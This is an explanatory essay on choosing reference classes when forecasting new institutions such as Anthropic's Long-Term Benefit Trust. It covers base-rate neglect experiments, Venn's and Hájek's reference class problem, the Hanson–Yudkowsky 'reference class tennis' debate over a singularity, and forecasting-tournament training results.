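# Choosing reference classes when forecasting institutions with no real precedent

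## Base rates and the problem of the new institution

Reference class forecasting predicts how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. Some of its best-known uses are in construction. Planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, according to the textbook chapter *The outside view*, so there is good reason to cut a passenger forecast for a new line by about a third before looking at the route. The method suits railways because there are many of them and they differ in fairly minor ways.

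Reference classes work much less well for new institutions. Anthropic, an AI company, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect members of its board. The trust exists to hold Anthropic to its stated public purpose when that purpose conflicts with profit. To estimate whether the trust will still be electing directors in ten years, a forecaster could start from the foundations that control several large Danish companies. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since the nineteenth century. The forecaster could also start from the outside panels that technology companies set up to oversee their own use of AI. Google announced such a panel in March 2019 and dissolved it in less than two weeks. Both comparisons capture something true about the trust, but they lead to opposite forecasts, a confident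 yes and something close to no, and the arithmetic of forecasting can't determine which comparison to use.

### The basic terms

A *reference class*, or comparison class, is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the present one to forecast from. The *base rate* is how often the outcome being forecast occurred within that class. An *analogy*, such as a comparison with Carlsberg alone or Google's panel alone, draws on only one or a few past cases, which are too few or too loosely similar to give a reliable frequency.

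A *prior* is the probability a forecaster starts from before weighing evidence specific to the case. Forecasters often use the base rate as the prior, then adjust it for that evidence. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives an example in an extract from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* published in McKinsey Quarterly. Someone guessing the height of an unknown woman should start from the average for women in her city, then adjust the guess on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team.

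In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, Ryan Beck, a professional forecaster at the prediction platform Metaculus, distinguishes two quantities that are both called base rates. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has exactly a 5% chance of having red hair. If North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of the last fifty years (Beck's figure is arbitrary), 5% may be a decent starting point for next year's forecast, but next year isn't picked at random, and politics will determine whether a test happens. Base rates for institutions are all of this second kind.

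Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguish the *inside view* from the *outside view* in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). An inside view is a forecast based on the case at hand, including its plan, its obstacles and the ways it might progress. An outside view, in the wording that Beck quotes, "focuses on the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar" to the present one in relevant respects. The forecaster then estimates where the present case falls in the distribution of that class. In the strict sense, an outside view needs a reference class and a count, but Beck warns that people now use the term for much else, from extending a trend to consulting their own intuition.

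*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces at length an example from Kahneman's own working life. In 1976 he was part of a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, each member wrote down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall other teams that had tried to develop a curriculum where none existed before, and to think of them at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up, and that the rest had all taken between seven and ten years to finish. The expert saw no reason to expect better of the present team, which was if anything slightly below average. The team members had professional expertise in the logic of forecasting, and none of them disputed the figures, but they went on with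 the project as before and took about eight years to finish it.

This is a good story but weak evidence for the outside view. Kahneman admits in the McKinsey Quarterly extract that the outside view's accuracy in this instance was a fluke, and he defends it on general grounds instead. He writes that it will show roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen", and choosing that class is most of the difficulty in forecasting a new institution.

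### The engineers and the lawyers

The curriculum team heard a base rate and set it aside. This is an example of what psychologists call *base-rate neglect*, the habit of giving too little weight to the base rate once details of the individual case are known. The classic demonstration is an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people the same story, but with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, which the experimenters said they had picked at random from the hundred, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful and conservative father of four with no interest in politics, who spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical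 puzzles.

Suppose a description fits 20% of engineers and 10% of lawyers. In a sample of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, it fits 6 engineers and 7 lawyers, so the probability that the man it describes is an engineer is 6/13, or 46%. In a sample of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, it fits 14 engineers and 3 lawyers, so the probability is 14/17, or 82%. The two groups' answers should therefore differ by about 36 percentage points because of the base rate alone, since the description is equally strong evidence in both cases.

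Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does this in one line if one works with odds. The odds after reading the description, O, equal the prior odds Q times the likelihood ratio R, which is how many times better the description fits engineers than lawyers:

O = Q × R

Doubling the prior odds raises them from 3/7 to 6/7 with 30 engineers, and from 7/3 to 14/3 with 70. The same rule shows how strong the evidence must be before the base rate stops mattering much.

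| How many times better the description fits engineers | Chance of an engineer, 30 in 100 | Chance of an engineer, 70 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 46% | 82% |
| 10 | 81% | 96% |
| 50 | 96% | 99% |

Kahneman and Tversky could not know how strongly a reader would take Jack's carpentry to point to engineering, but their clever design meant they did not need to. That strength, R, cancels when we divide the odds given by people who heard "70 engineers" by the odds given by people who heard "30 engineers", leaving 7/3 over 3/7, or 5.44. If the "30 engineers" group gives a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, or odds of one to one, the "70 engineers" group ought to give him odds of 5.44 to one, or about 84%.

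Subjects who were told that 70% of the men were engineers gave an average probability of 55% across the five descriptions, against 50% for those told 30%. The difference was statistically significant but far too small. The subjects did understand the base rate, because when they were told nothing about a man, the two groups correctly answered 70% and 30%. But when they read about Dick, whose description (thirty, married, able, popular with colleagues) was written to give no clue to his profession, both groups said 50%, although the right answers were still 70% and 30%.

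Kahneman and Tversky explained this by *representativeness*: people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles their picture of the type. In another of their studies, 114 graduate students of psychology read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and rather mechanical young man with a taste for science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with a separate group's ranking of how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field. More than 95% of them thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities and education, although a third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The sketch was based on projective personality tests, and the students' median estimate was that predictions from such tests are right only 23% of the time. By the ordinary rule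 of statistical prediction, the less accurate the evidence, the closer the forecast should stay to the base rate, but the students followed the sketch despite doubting its accuracy.

Forecasters can easily make the same substitution with institutions. If they ask what a trust reminds them of, they are judging resemblance, and an answer will come to mind long before they have counted how many such trusts there were or how many lasted.

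### How far people neglect base rates

Later psychologists criticized the experiment because nobody had actually drawn Jack at random from the hundred. Kahneman and Tversky wrote the descriptions themselves, and a base rate of 30 in 100 is relevant to Jack only if he was drawn at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, suspected that readers partly noticed this. They gave the example of a guest at the dean's birthday party who meets a 50-year-old man and wants to guess his profession. The guest would be foolish to start from the share of each profession among men in the country, because the people at the party are not a random sample.

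Gigerenzer and colleagues ran the experiment again with 97 students in Constance. About half read the original cover story, and their average answers differed by 9.8 points between the two base rates. The others watched the experimenter fold ten sheets of paper, marked on the back for engineers and lawyers in the stated proportion, and shake them in an urn. They then drew one themselves, and their average answers differed by 17.3 points. For Dick, the difference was 1.2 points with the cover story and 17.8 with the urn. The students in the urn condition were still about ten points short of what Bayes' rule requires, but they were closer to that than to ignoring the base rates. In a second experiment, with a problem about soccer, the researchers could not distinguish their subjects' answers from Bayesian ones.

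Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the literature and concluded that psychologists had "oversold" the fallacy. Koehler argued that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem is stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable. Another of Koehler's criticisms applies directly to institutions. Experimenters give people clear numbers, but real-world base rates are "ambiguous, unreliable, and unstable", and research had paid little attention to how people use them or should use them.

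Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer that people also make large, systematic errors about frequencies, so presenting problems as frequencies does not eliminate the errors. Gigerenzer (1996) answered the same year, in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, that they had misstated the claim. In Gigerenzer's account, the dispute was over norms of reasoning that are too narrow and heuristics so vague that they "explain everything and nothing".

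Much more data now exists on how people judge Jack. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, included a shorter version of the question, with Jack as the only description and no bonus for accuracy. Those told that there were 30 engineers put the chance that he was one at 52% on average, and those told that there were 70 put it at 68%. A later wave of the survey had nearly the same result. The 16-point gap is three times the one found in 1973, so Koehler was right that people use base rates. But they use them too little, as Kahneman and Tversky said. Someone who says 52% with 30 engineers should say about 86% with 70, and the respondents' average rose by a little under half that much.

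A new institution is not drawn at random from a population of institutions. Its founders have usually read about earlier ones and tried to avoid what made them fail, so it might be expected to do better than the base rate. But they may also have chosen an unusually hard problem because the easy ones already had institutions, which is a reason to expect worse. In forecasting tournaments, forecasts that use base rates are still more accurate on average, but a base rate carries less authority for a new institution than it would for a random draw.

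### Venn's dilemma

In every version of the experiment, someone tells the subjects which class Jack belongs to, but forecasters of institutions have to choose the class themselves. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1876, in passages that Beck quotes. Every individual thing, Venn wrote, has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes", and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Anthropic's trust, for example, is a trust, an unusual kind of shareholder, an American legal arrangement of the 2020s, and a promise that a company made about itself. Each description puts it in a different reference class with a different record.

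Venn saw a conflict between two principles for choosing a reference class. A narrower class fits the case better, but it contains fewer cases, and eventually too few for a frequency to mean anything. Beck's example is inflation. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a forecaster estimating the chance of an American inflation rate above 5% could note that it had happened in 15 of the previous 73 years, about 20%. A forecaster who thought only modern monetary conditions were relevant could note that it had happened in none of the previous 30.

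As Beck says, a base rate of zero is rarely sensible. A common repair is the rule of succession of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so none in 30 becomes 1 in 32, or 3%. The rule also shows how much a forecast from a narrow class depends on which precedents are in it. With only two close precedents, it gives an institution a 3 in 4 chance of survival if both survived and 1 in 4 if both failed. Either result is 25 points from an even chance, and replacing one of two survivors with a precedent that failed returns the forecast to 1 in 2.

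When one candidate class contains another, as all years contain recent years, the forecaster can at least see the trade-off between having more cases and having more similar ones. Venn thought classes that only partly overlap were more troublesome. Suppose that nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, and that nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both figures can be true and both apply to a consumptive Englishman, but they support opposite conclusions about whether he should go. The proper course is to find out how consumptive English people in particular have fared there. If nobody knows, one can still reason that the state of a man's lungs probably matters more than his place of birth, though Venn added that this brings in knowledge from outside the two statistics.

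Anthropic's trust poses the same problem as John Venn's example of the consumptive Englishman, who belongs to two reference classes with conflicting base rates. The trust can be classed with foundations or with ethics panels, but few other institutions resemble both.

People usually raise the reference class problem against frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency within some class, so that changing the class changes the probability. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that rival theories of probability face the same problem, so adopting one of them would not remove the need to choose a class. Subjectivism, for example, defines a probability as a person's degree of confidence. If it requires only that a person's degrees of confidence be consistent with one another, it avoids the problem, but it then allows a forecaster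 to put the trust's survival at either 5% or 95%. If it also requires confidence to follow known frequencies, somebody has to decide which frequencies. Hájek concludes that the problem "besets those theories that are genuinely informative", and that the theories which avoid it give no guidance.

Hájek thinks that half of the difficulty, which he calls the metaphysical problem, dissolves because probability is always probability *given* something. On this account, the trust has no single chance of surviving. Its chance given that it is a controlling foundation may differ, for example, from its chance given that it is a company's ethics arrangement, and these numbers no more contradict each other than Venn's two statistics did. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains, because a forecaster who must publish one number still has to choose what to take as given.

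### What "no precedent" means

People who call an institution unprecedented usually mean that it combines familiar parts in a new way. Anthropic, for example, is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Many such companies exist. Trusts, another of its parts, are centuries old, and investors have elected directors, and quarrelled with founders over who may elect them, for about as long as there have been companies. Each part has its own reference class, and the forecaster has to decide which part drives the outcome.

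Choosing a reference class requires a judgment about causes, so the inside view shapes the outside view from the start. If a body like the trust survives because it has a legal hold on votes that managers cannot revoke, the Danish foundations are the better class, since Google's panel could only advise. If it survives because of its funders' goodwill, the panel is the better guide despite its different legal form, and an AI company that needs enormous sums from outside investors has reason to worry. Forecasters can look for evidence on which explanation is right, such as whether advisory bodies die faster than bodies with votes, or whether foundations lose control when their companies need capital. Those who skip this step and simply set one class against another end up in what is now called "reference class tennis".

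There is also reason to be wary of the word "unprecedented". Kahneman and Lovallo write in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers "have a strong tendency to consider problems as unique". This tendency feeds optimism, because a problem seen as unique has no discouraging statistics to compare it with. The curriculum team could have called its project unprecedented, since the curriculum did not yet exist, but Kahneman asked the expert about teams that had developed a curriculum *where none existed before*. Being the first of its kind was therefore a condition of belonging to the reference class, which still had enough members for their record to be alarming.

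### Three questions about an institution

Much confusion over precedents comes from conflating three questions that need different reference classes: whether an institution will be created, whether it will last, and whether it will do what its founders designed it to do.

For forecasting whether a proposed institution will be founded, the reference class is proposals, including those abandoned in committee or at the term-sheet stage. A directory of existing institutions doesn't help, because it lists only proposals that succeeded. For forecasting whether an institution will last, the class is institutions that were founded, followed from the start and including those that later closed. Records for this class are often good, because foundations and treaty organisations leave papers when they start and when they end. The hardest class to find is the one for forecasting whether an institution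 will work as intended when tested. The relevant cases are institutions that faced the kind of test their founders had in mind, and many never face it or face it in private. A trust that has never overruled its company may oversee a company that behaves well, or it may have survived because it never tried to overrule it.

The chances that a new institution will be founded, that it will last, and that it will do its job can differ widely. Suppose a proposed international agency has an even chance of being founded, a 90% chance of surviving ten years if founded, and a one-in-three chance of doing its job if it survives. The chance that it will exist and be doing its job ten years after its planned founding is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.33, or about 15%. A forecaster who says 90%, meaning survival once founded, may agree about every fact in the case with one who says 15%, meaning all three outcomes together.

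Even in Kahneman's curriculum example, the expert's statistics covered only whether teams finish and how long they take. They were a good guide to both, but they did not cover whether any school would use the result. According to a comment under *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, the finished curriculum apparently "never saw daylight". Similarly, the Carlsberg Foundation's long life is evidence about whether Anthropic's trust will last, but hardly any evidence about whether its trustees would vote against the company's investors on a safety question.

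## The singularity dispute and the name "reference class tennis"

The name "reference class tennis" comes from an argument about the *singularity*, here meaning a sudden and enormous acceleration of change caused by machine intelligence. Robin Hanson, an economist, chose a reference class that made a singularity look overdue. The blogger taw chose one in which nothing of the kind had ever happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, offered a third, mainly to show how easy such classes were to find. All three knew roughly the same history but disagreed about which parts of it to count.

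Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued over this on a mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to permit an outside view, which he thought needed something close to repeated, independent draws from one distribution. Hanson found this far too strict and proposed a class on the spot, made up of events whose predictors had said that nothing else was like them. Someone could collect such predictions and record how many came true and how long they took. The choice was clever because, as with Kahneman's curricula, a case qualified for the class by being unprecedented.

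Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had chosen the class after hearing the question, with a fair idea of what he would find in it. He asked why Hanson shouldn't instead use all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names, like Hanson's, end in N. Nobody had compiled a list of such predictions, so whoever compiled one would also decide which predictions counted. Kahneman's team was better off because it had an obvious class and an expert who remembered the cases. Yudkowsky refused to list what makes a class obvious because he expected people to argue their way around every item, but by 2010 he had a criterion.

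### Hanson's growth jumps

Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a future singularity took an inside view, imagining in detail how it might happen. He looked instead at very long-run growth, which he thought stayed steady for long periods but on rare occasions became much faster with little warning. He counted perhaps four such changes: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The dates and doubling times below are Hanson's, as Yudkowsky (2010) restated them in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. The last column is calculated by division.

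| What was growing | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | about 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | 57 times (using 15 years) |

Hanson concluded that another jump was perhaps overdue, that the transition would take a few years at most, and that the new doubling time would be "a week to a month". Yudkowsky later gave Hanson's figure as one to two weeks.

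This extrapolation is fragile even for someone who accepts the class, because four growth modes give only three ratios. If the next jump is the size of one of those three, today's doubling time of 15 years would fall to between three weeks and three months, which is mostly slower than Hanson's range. If one measures industry by its early doubling time of 58 years, its jump was only 15-fold, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about a year. Even if the three ratios in the table are random draws from a single population, the standard 95% prediction interval for a fourth, calculated on their logarithms, puts the next doubling time anywhere between about 21 hours and more than five years.

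Hanson also used this history to forecast who would gain. Early adopters of each new growth mode seemed to have gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than early adopters of the one before, so he expected the next transition to bring only moderate inequality, not an AI in a basement taking over the world. To judge whether the trend would continue, he asked what had caused it. His answers included that people had become better at sharing information, which let new insights spread without their holders displacing everyone else, and that interdependent rivals find it harder to displace each other. Britain, for instance, started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. These arguments are reasonable, but they concern mechanisms, so a forecast that depends on them is partly an inside view.

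Hanson ended by warning that people keep using inside views even after hearing that outside views work better, because inside views let them show off what they know. They justify this, he wrote, by calling the present case exceptional. He reminded readers of claims that the old rules did not apply to the dotcom economy, and told them to expect similar excuses about the singularity. That is a fair description of many *"this time is different" arguments*, which are claims that a base rate does not apply because the present case differs from past ones in a way that matters. But Hanson was also accusing future critics of vanity if they doubted that four growth modes made a good class.

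Hanson was more modest about the forecast itself. His article *Economics Of The Singularity*, from the same month's IEEE Spectrum, argued that history was a series of abrupt jumps. According to an extract in *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008), he put the speed-up from one era to the next at between 60 and 250 times. The printed version said he expected a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He commented on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that his last draft had said only that one as dramatic as those revolutions "may" come.

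### taw's zero

In the January 2010 LessWrong post *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw asked why so many of the site's readers expected a singularity. taw wrote that beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, form a huge class with a success rate of 0%. Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, belonged in taw's view to another such class, promises of eternal life. taw saw three ways for readers to respond: accept a very low probability, as taw did; find a convincing class in which such things are highly probable; or identify situations in which the outside view fails badly and people somehow predict reliably without it.

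Readers immediately proposed other classes. One grouped cryonics with techniques that bring people back from what once counted as irreversible death, such as heart transplants and CPR. He then objected to his own suggestion because all his examples concerned the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain. Yudkowsky assigned all of taw's scepticism to the class "beliefs the future will be just like the past", with a success rate of zero. He added "PONG" and told taw to make the next move in "the wonderful game of Reference Class Tennis". When a reader asked why taw's scepticism belonged in that class, Yudkowsky answered that it didn't.

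The name is now used for any exchange in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion. A participant in the thread called Roko explained well why this is possible, suggesting that when people group things by visible features, they usually also group them by hidden features that determine what happens next. Someone who groups cryonics with religious afterlives, because both promise a very long life, is guessing that whatever made the afterlives fail also applies to freezing, while someone who groups it with medical treatments based on accepted science is making a different guess about which features matter.

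taw's 0% was weaker than it looked. taw listed no cases, and one commenter pointed out that a person who gives cryonics a 5% chance contradicts the record only if fewer than 5% of similar forecasts came true, which nobody had checked. A run of failures takes a long time to establish that. If the true success rate is 5%, there is still a 36% chance of seeing 20 failures in a row, and it takes 59 before the chance drops below 5%. A huge class may well hold 59 cases, but they need to be independent, and prophets borrow from one another. taw acknowledged in the comments that real samples are almost never close to independent.

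Another commenter objected that the method would rule out every invention. Until something works for the first time, the record of attempts at it is either empty or all failures. Likewise, a forecaster who classes a proposed agency with "agencies of a kind that has never existed" will get a base rate of zero every time, even for agencies that governments later founded.

taw's reply was that highly unusual things do happen, but hardly anyone can predict them reliably, however obvious they seem afterwards. The example was the fall of the Soviet Union. A commenter objected that everyone he had known in the intelligence community in the late 1980s gave the Soviet Union ten years at most. Hanson asked whether anybody had documented this, and the commenter, after asking around, came back mainly with anecdotes. Yudkowsky later offered a counterexample of his own in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's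 Wager is Even Worse*. A sceptic could have put nuclear chain reactions in the class of amazing new energy sources, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw them, in the class of people who think the fate of the world depends on them, and would have got a tiny probability either way. This shows that such classes can mislead. But Szilard is famous because he was right, so his case says little about how often they do.

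### Homework and the similarity test

Yudkowsky made his full argument in February 2010, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He began with the experiments behind the outside view's good reputation. Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it, the same margin they reported for similar work in the past. In another study, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who simply named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average.

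Suppose a new student plans to finish an assignment eight days early. For each of the last three assignments, the student planned to finish about ten days early but finished only one or two days early. Yudkowsky thought the evidence justified two separate steps. First, a forecaster can predict that the student will finish about one day early, because there are many past cases, they closely resemble one another and the new one, and the same habits are probably at work each time. Second, the forecaster can stop there and ignore the student's explanation of why this time will be different, because experiments have shown that thinking about the specifics makes students more optimistic but no more accurate. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

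He found Hanson's extrapolation from the growth modes interesting but did not accept it, because the four cases were too different from a machine that improves its own design. He objected more strongly to Hanson's suggestion that further argument would probably make the estimate worse, which he thought had no support in this case. The evidence for it came from studies of students and shoppers, and nobody had shown that detailed reasoning made forecasts of economic revolutions less accurate.

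Yudkowsky therefore wanted to confine the outside view to past cases that are at least as similar to the new case as they are to each other, with similar forces at work in each. He regarded anything looser as analogy. To show how little an analogy settles, he proposed a class of huge changes in how optimisation happens. Its two earlier members were the origin of life and the point at which human design joined evolution as a source of complex things. The lesson of this class was that people who expect business as usual end up looking "pathetically overconservative", but he did not ask anyone to rely on it. He wrote that whatever happened, people could say afterwards that it had resembled the origin of life, the invention of agriculture, or the apocalypse of Daniel.

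The test is useful against a tight class. The Danish foundations that control old industrial companies share a country, a legal form and a long history, and Anthropic's trust differs from any of them more than they differ from each other. By Yudkowsky's standard they are an analogy for the trust, however many there are. The test is much weaker against a loose class, because a new case can differ greatly from the members and still differ no more than they do from each other. Hanson could fairly have asked whether AI differs more from a factory than a factory does from an animal brain. With a loose class, the test depends mostly on the requirement of similar forces, which again takes a judgment about causes.

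It may also be too strict. A reader of taw's post listed long-range forecasts that had done well by ignoring the details. Economies had kept growing at 2% or 3% a year despite fears of running out of coal or food, and parties that seemed to have a permanent hold on power had lost it. No two recessions or election landslides are quite alike, but the base rate was still a better guide than the commentary of the day. Yudkowsky agreed that these were good examples, though he thought they might be cherry-picked, and asked what someone using the outside view would have predicted about nuclear weapons, the end of the Cold War or the internet.

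Even when a class fails the test, the inside view may be no better. One participant argued that if there is too little data to find a reference class, there is probably too little for any other kind of reasoning, since clever people have predicted the future extremely badly despite having good reasons. Yudkowsky claimed more modestly that causal reasoning could support a vague prediction that something will eventually happen. In 2005 he had said that anyone who tried to put a date on AI was "screwed". A professional forecaster can seldom be that vague about a new institution, but can at least give a wider range.

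### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in the comments that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the argument, because he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's case and had responded with much more than a projection from the last three jumps. The record supports him, since their long series of blog posts on the subject, together with the transcript of a further debate in 2011, now fills most of a book. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but maintained that the June 2008 post had done so by treating disagreement as a sign of vanity. Another commenter thought Hanson had only been frank about which kinds of argument were likely to persuade him.

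Hanson's more important reply was that inside and outside views differ by degree. Every forecast describes the world in abstractions. Outside views tend to use abstractions close to the surface, whose value is widely known, while inside views tend to use deeper ones and longer chains of inference. Hanson cared about how well grounded an abstraction is, so he suggested that he and Yudkowsky compare the reliability, ambiguity and track record of the abstractions each preferred, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". For Anthropic's trust, "elects members of the board" is near the surface, and anyone can check it in the company's documents. "Puts safety before profit" is deeper, and a forecaster who relies on it should be able to say how often people have judged that correctly in advance.

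Yudkowsky doubted that this would settle anything if one side could win by declaring its abstractions closer to the surface. He preferred to list the underlying events without their labels and ask how much we can infer from them about the future. He thought the invention of agriculture, when described that way, was rather weak evidence about self-improving AI. A forecaster could use both procedures, the first to guard against elaborate theories with no record of success and the second to guard against labels like "singularity" that make unlike things sound alike.

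The same thread has a smaller example of reference class tennis. Hanson thought that the obvious outside view of contact with aliens was the record of earlier contacts. An opponent asked why one shouldn't instead extrapolate from the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and expect extremely peaceful aliens. Hanson also accepted as an outside statistic that no stars appear to have been eaten, which was weak evidence that aliens don't eat stars. A participant then argued that in cases like these people search for a class that supports a conclusion they already hold, which they reached at best by an inside view and at worst by wishful thinking. The participant added that crying "Outside View!" hides the reasoning behind the choice of class.

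This is probably the most useful observation in the exchange. It applies to Hanson, who had a theory of growth before he had a list of growth modes, and to the rival class that Yudkowsky made up. If forecasters state the inside view behind a class, others can criticize the choice of class as well as the count of cases in it.

### The proposal to stop saying "outside view"

In June 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier urged people to use the outside view far more, proposed in *Taboo "Outside View"* that they stop using the phrase. He opened with a remark he had heard, that nobody has ever seen the rapid rise of human-level AI, so understanding it requires the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would be much more effective if many such events had already happened.

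Kokotajlo listed the things people called an outside view, working from memory of hundreds of conversations. Some people counted how often similar events had occurred. Others extended a trend, took an intuitive average of several methods, shifted an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, deferred to a survey or a market, or doubted a claim because it sounded like science fiction. Some meant only that an event seemed improbable to them. Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both this list and his list of things people called inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class.

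He thought each of these methods had its place, and he wanted people to call each by its own name. Reference class forecasting had earned a good reputation in experiments and tournaments, and he objected to people claiming that reputation for other methods. Someone who adds a few years to a forecast for AI because they believe a community is biased towards early dates is choosing the number of years by intuition, and may be ignoring biases in the other direction. The original research instead used reference classes to correct biases.

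Kokotajlo also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which he allowed to have fewer and less similar cases. Crediting Yudkowsky, he added that people often call something a reference class when it is only an analogy. By this standard, Hanson's growth modes are an analogy because there are so few of them, and taw's new worlds are one because they have so little in common. The difference is one of degree, and Kokotajlo didn't say how many cases a reference class needs.

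Two later reviewers of the post defended the broader term. One had found the distinction between inside and outside views extremely helpful in practice, and argued that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism" but don't need to give those words up. Briefly avoiding a word can help people remember what they meant by it, but Kokotajlo wanted a permanent ban, and the reviewer remembered the slogan "taboo the outside view" as mostly bad for conversations. The other reviewer agreed that the term had made Hanson's argument from growth modes seem stronger than it was, but kept using it for reasoning from patterns, and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms. Used this way, "outside view" does not imply scientific support.

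The first reviewer's milder advice was to ask speakers exactly what they mean. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his own version. He doubted that whatever the items on his list have in common has any bearing on accuracy, and he suggested a poll on whether the taboo had helped or harmed discussion. For published forecasts he has the better case, because a reader can check the statement that 3 of 20 similar bodies closed within ten years but can hardly check "unlikely, on the outside view".

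### The dispute since then

People still use both arguments. An update to a model of AI timelines linked to Kokotajlo's post in December 2025, as did the essay *P(doom) is a Dumb Meme* in June 2026. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, from August 2025, recommends the outside view for processes whose details are unknown, calls reference class tennis an established sport, and cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano for the view that disputes over classes are inevitable. People choose their terms more carefully than they did in 2010, and at least one defender of the broad term no longer claims that Hanson's growth modes carried special authority, but there is still no agreed way to decide between two classes.

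Two remedies have been around for years. A commenter under *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* recommended intersecting the rival classes, but this runs into Venn's difficulty that the overlap may contain no cases. *Multitudinous outside views*, by the superforecaster David Manheim (superforecasters ranked in roughly the top 2% for accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments), advises considering several models instead of looking for the correct one. Manheim expects that a dozen AI researchers would supply at least a dozen reference classes.

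Using several classes keeps a forecaster from relying entirely on a bad one, but if the classes are weighted equally, the forecast depends on how many each side has thought of. Suppose Hanson's class makes a singularity within a century nearly certain and taw's makes it nearly impossible. Their average is about 50%. If Yudkowsky's class also makes a singularity nearly certain, including it raises the average to about 67%, even though he invented it to show that such classes prove nothing.

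## What forecasting tournaments and analogy experiments found

Hanson, taw and Yudkowsky were arguing about an event that might be decades away, so nobody could score their forecasts. In forecasting tournaments, people predict events a few months away and the organizers score every answer. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran tournaments on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them, including one on whether a short course in forecasting makes people more accurate.

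### An hour of training

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report four years of results from a project that randomly assigned volunteers to take a course of no more than an hour or to go without it. The course covered base rates, averaging independent estimates, statistical models, revising a forecast on new evidence, and common biases. The project later arranged the lessons under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, where C stands for comparison classes.

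The tournaments used the *Brier score*, the squared error of a probability forecast, for which lower is better. They used the original version, which adds up the squared errors on every possible answer, so a yes-or-no question scores between 0 and 2. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.32. Trained forecasters did better than untrained ones by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Improving on 0.32 by 10% is like saying 83% and being right 83% of the time, instead of 80%. The improvement was modest, but the training took an hour and the benefit lasted to the end of each year's tournament.

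This is good evidence that the course works, but much weaker evidence that comparison classes are the reason. In the first year, the project gave another 113 people a different course, scenario training, which taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes at work, and imagine best and worst cases. That is close to a course in the inside view. It didn't include comparison classes, yet its students improved by 11%, and Chang and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the two courses. Both courses included warnings about bias, and both may have made people try harder. Trained forecasters revised their answers more often in the first year, which accounted for part of their advantage. The project merged the two courses in the second year, so it never repeated the comparison.

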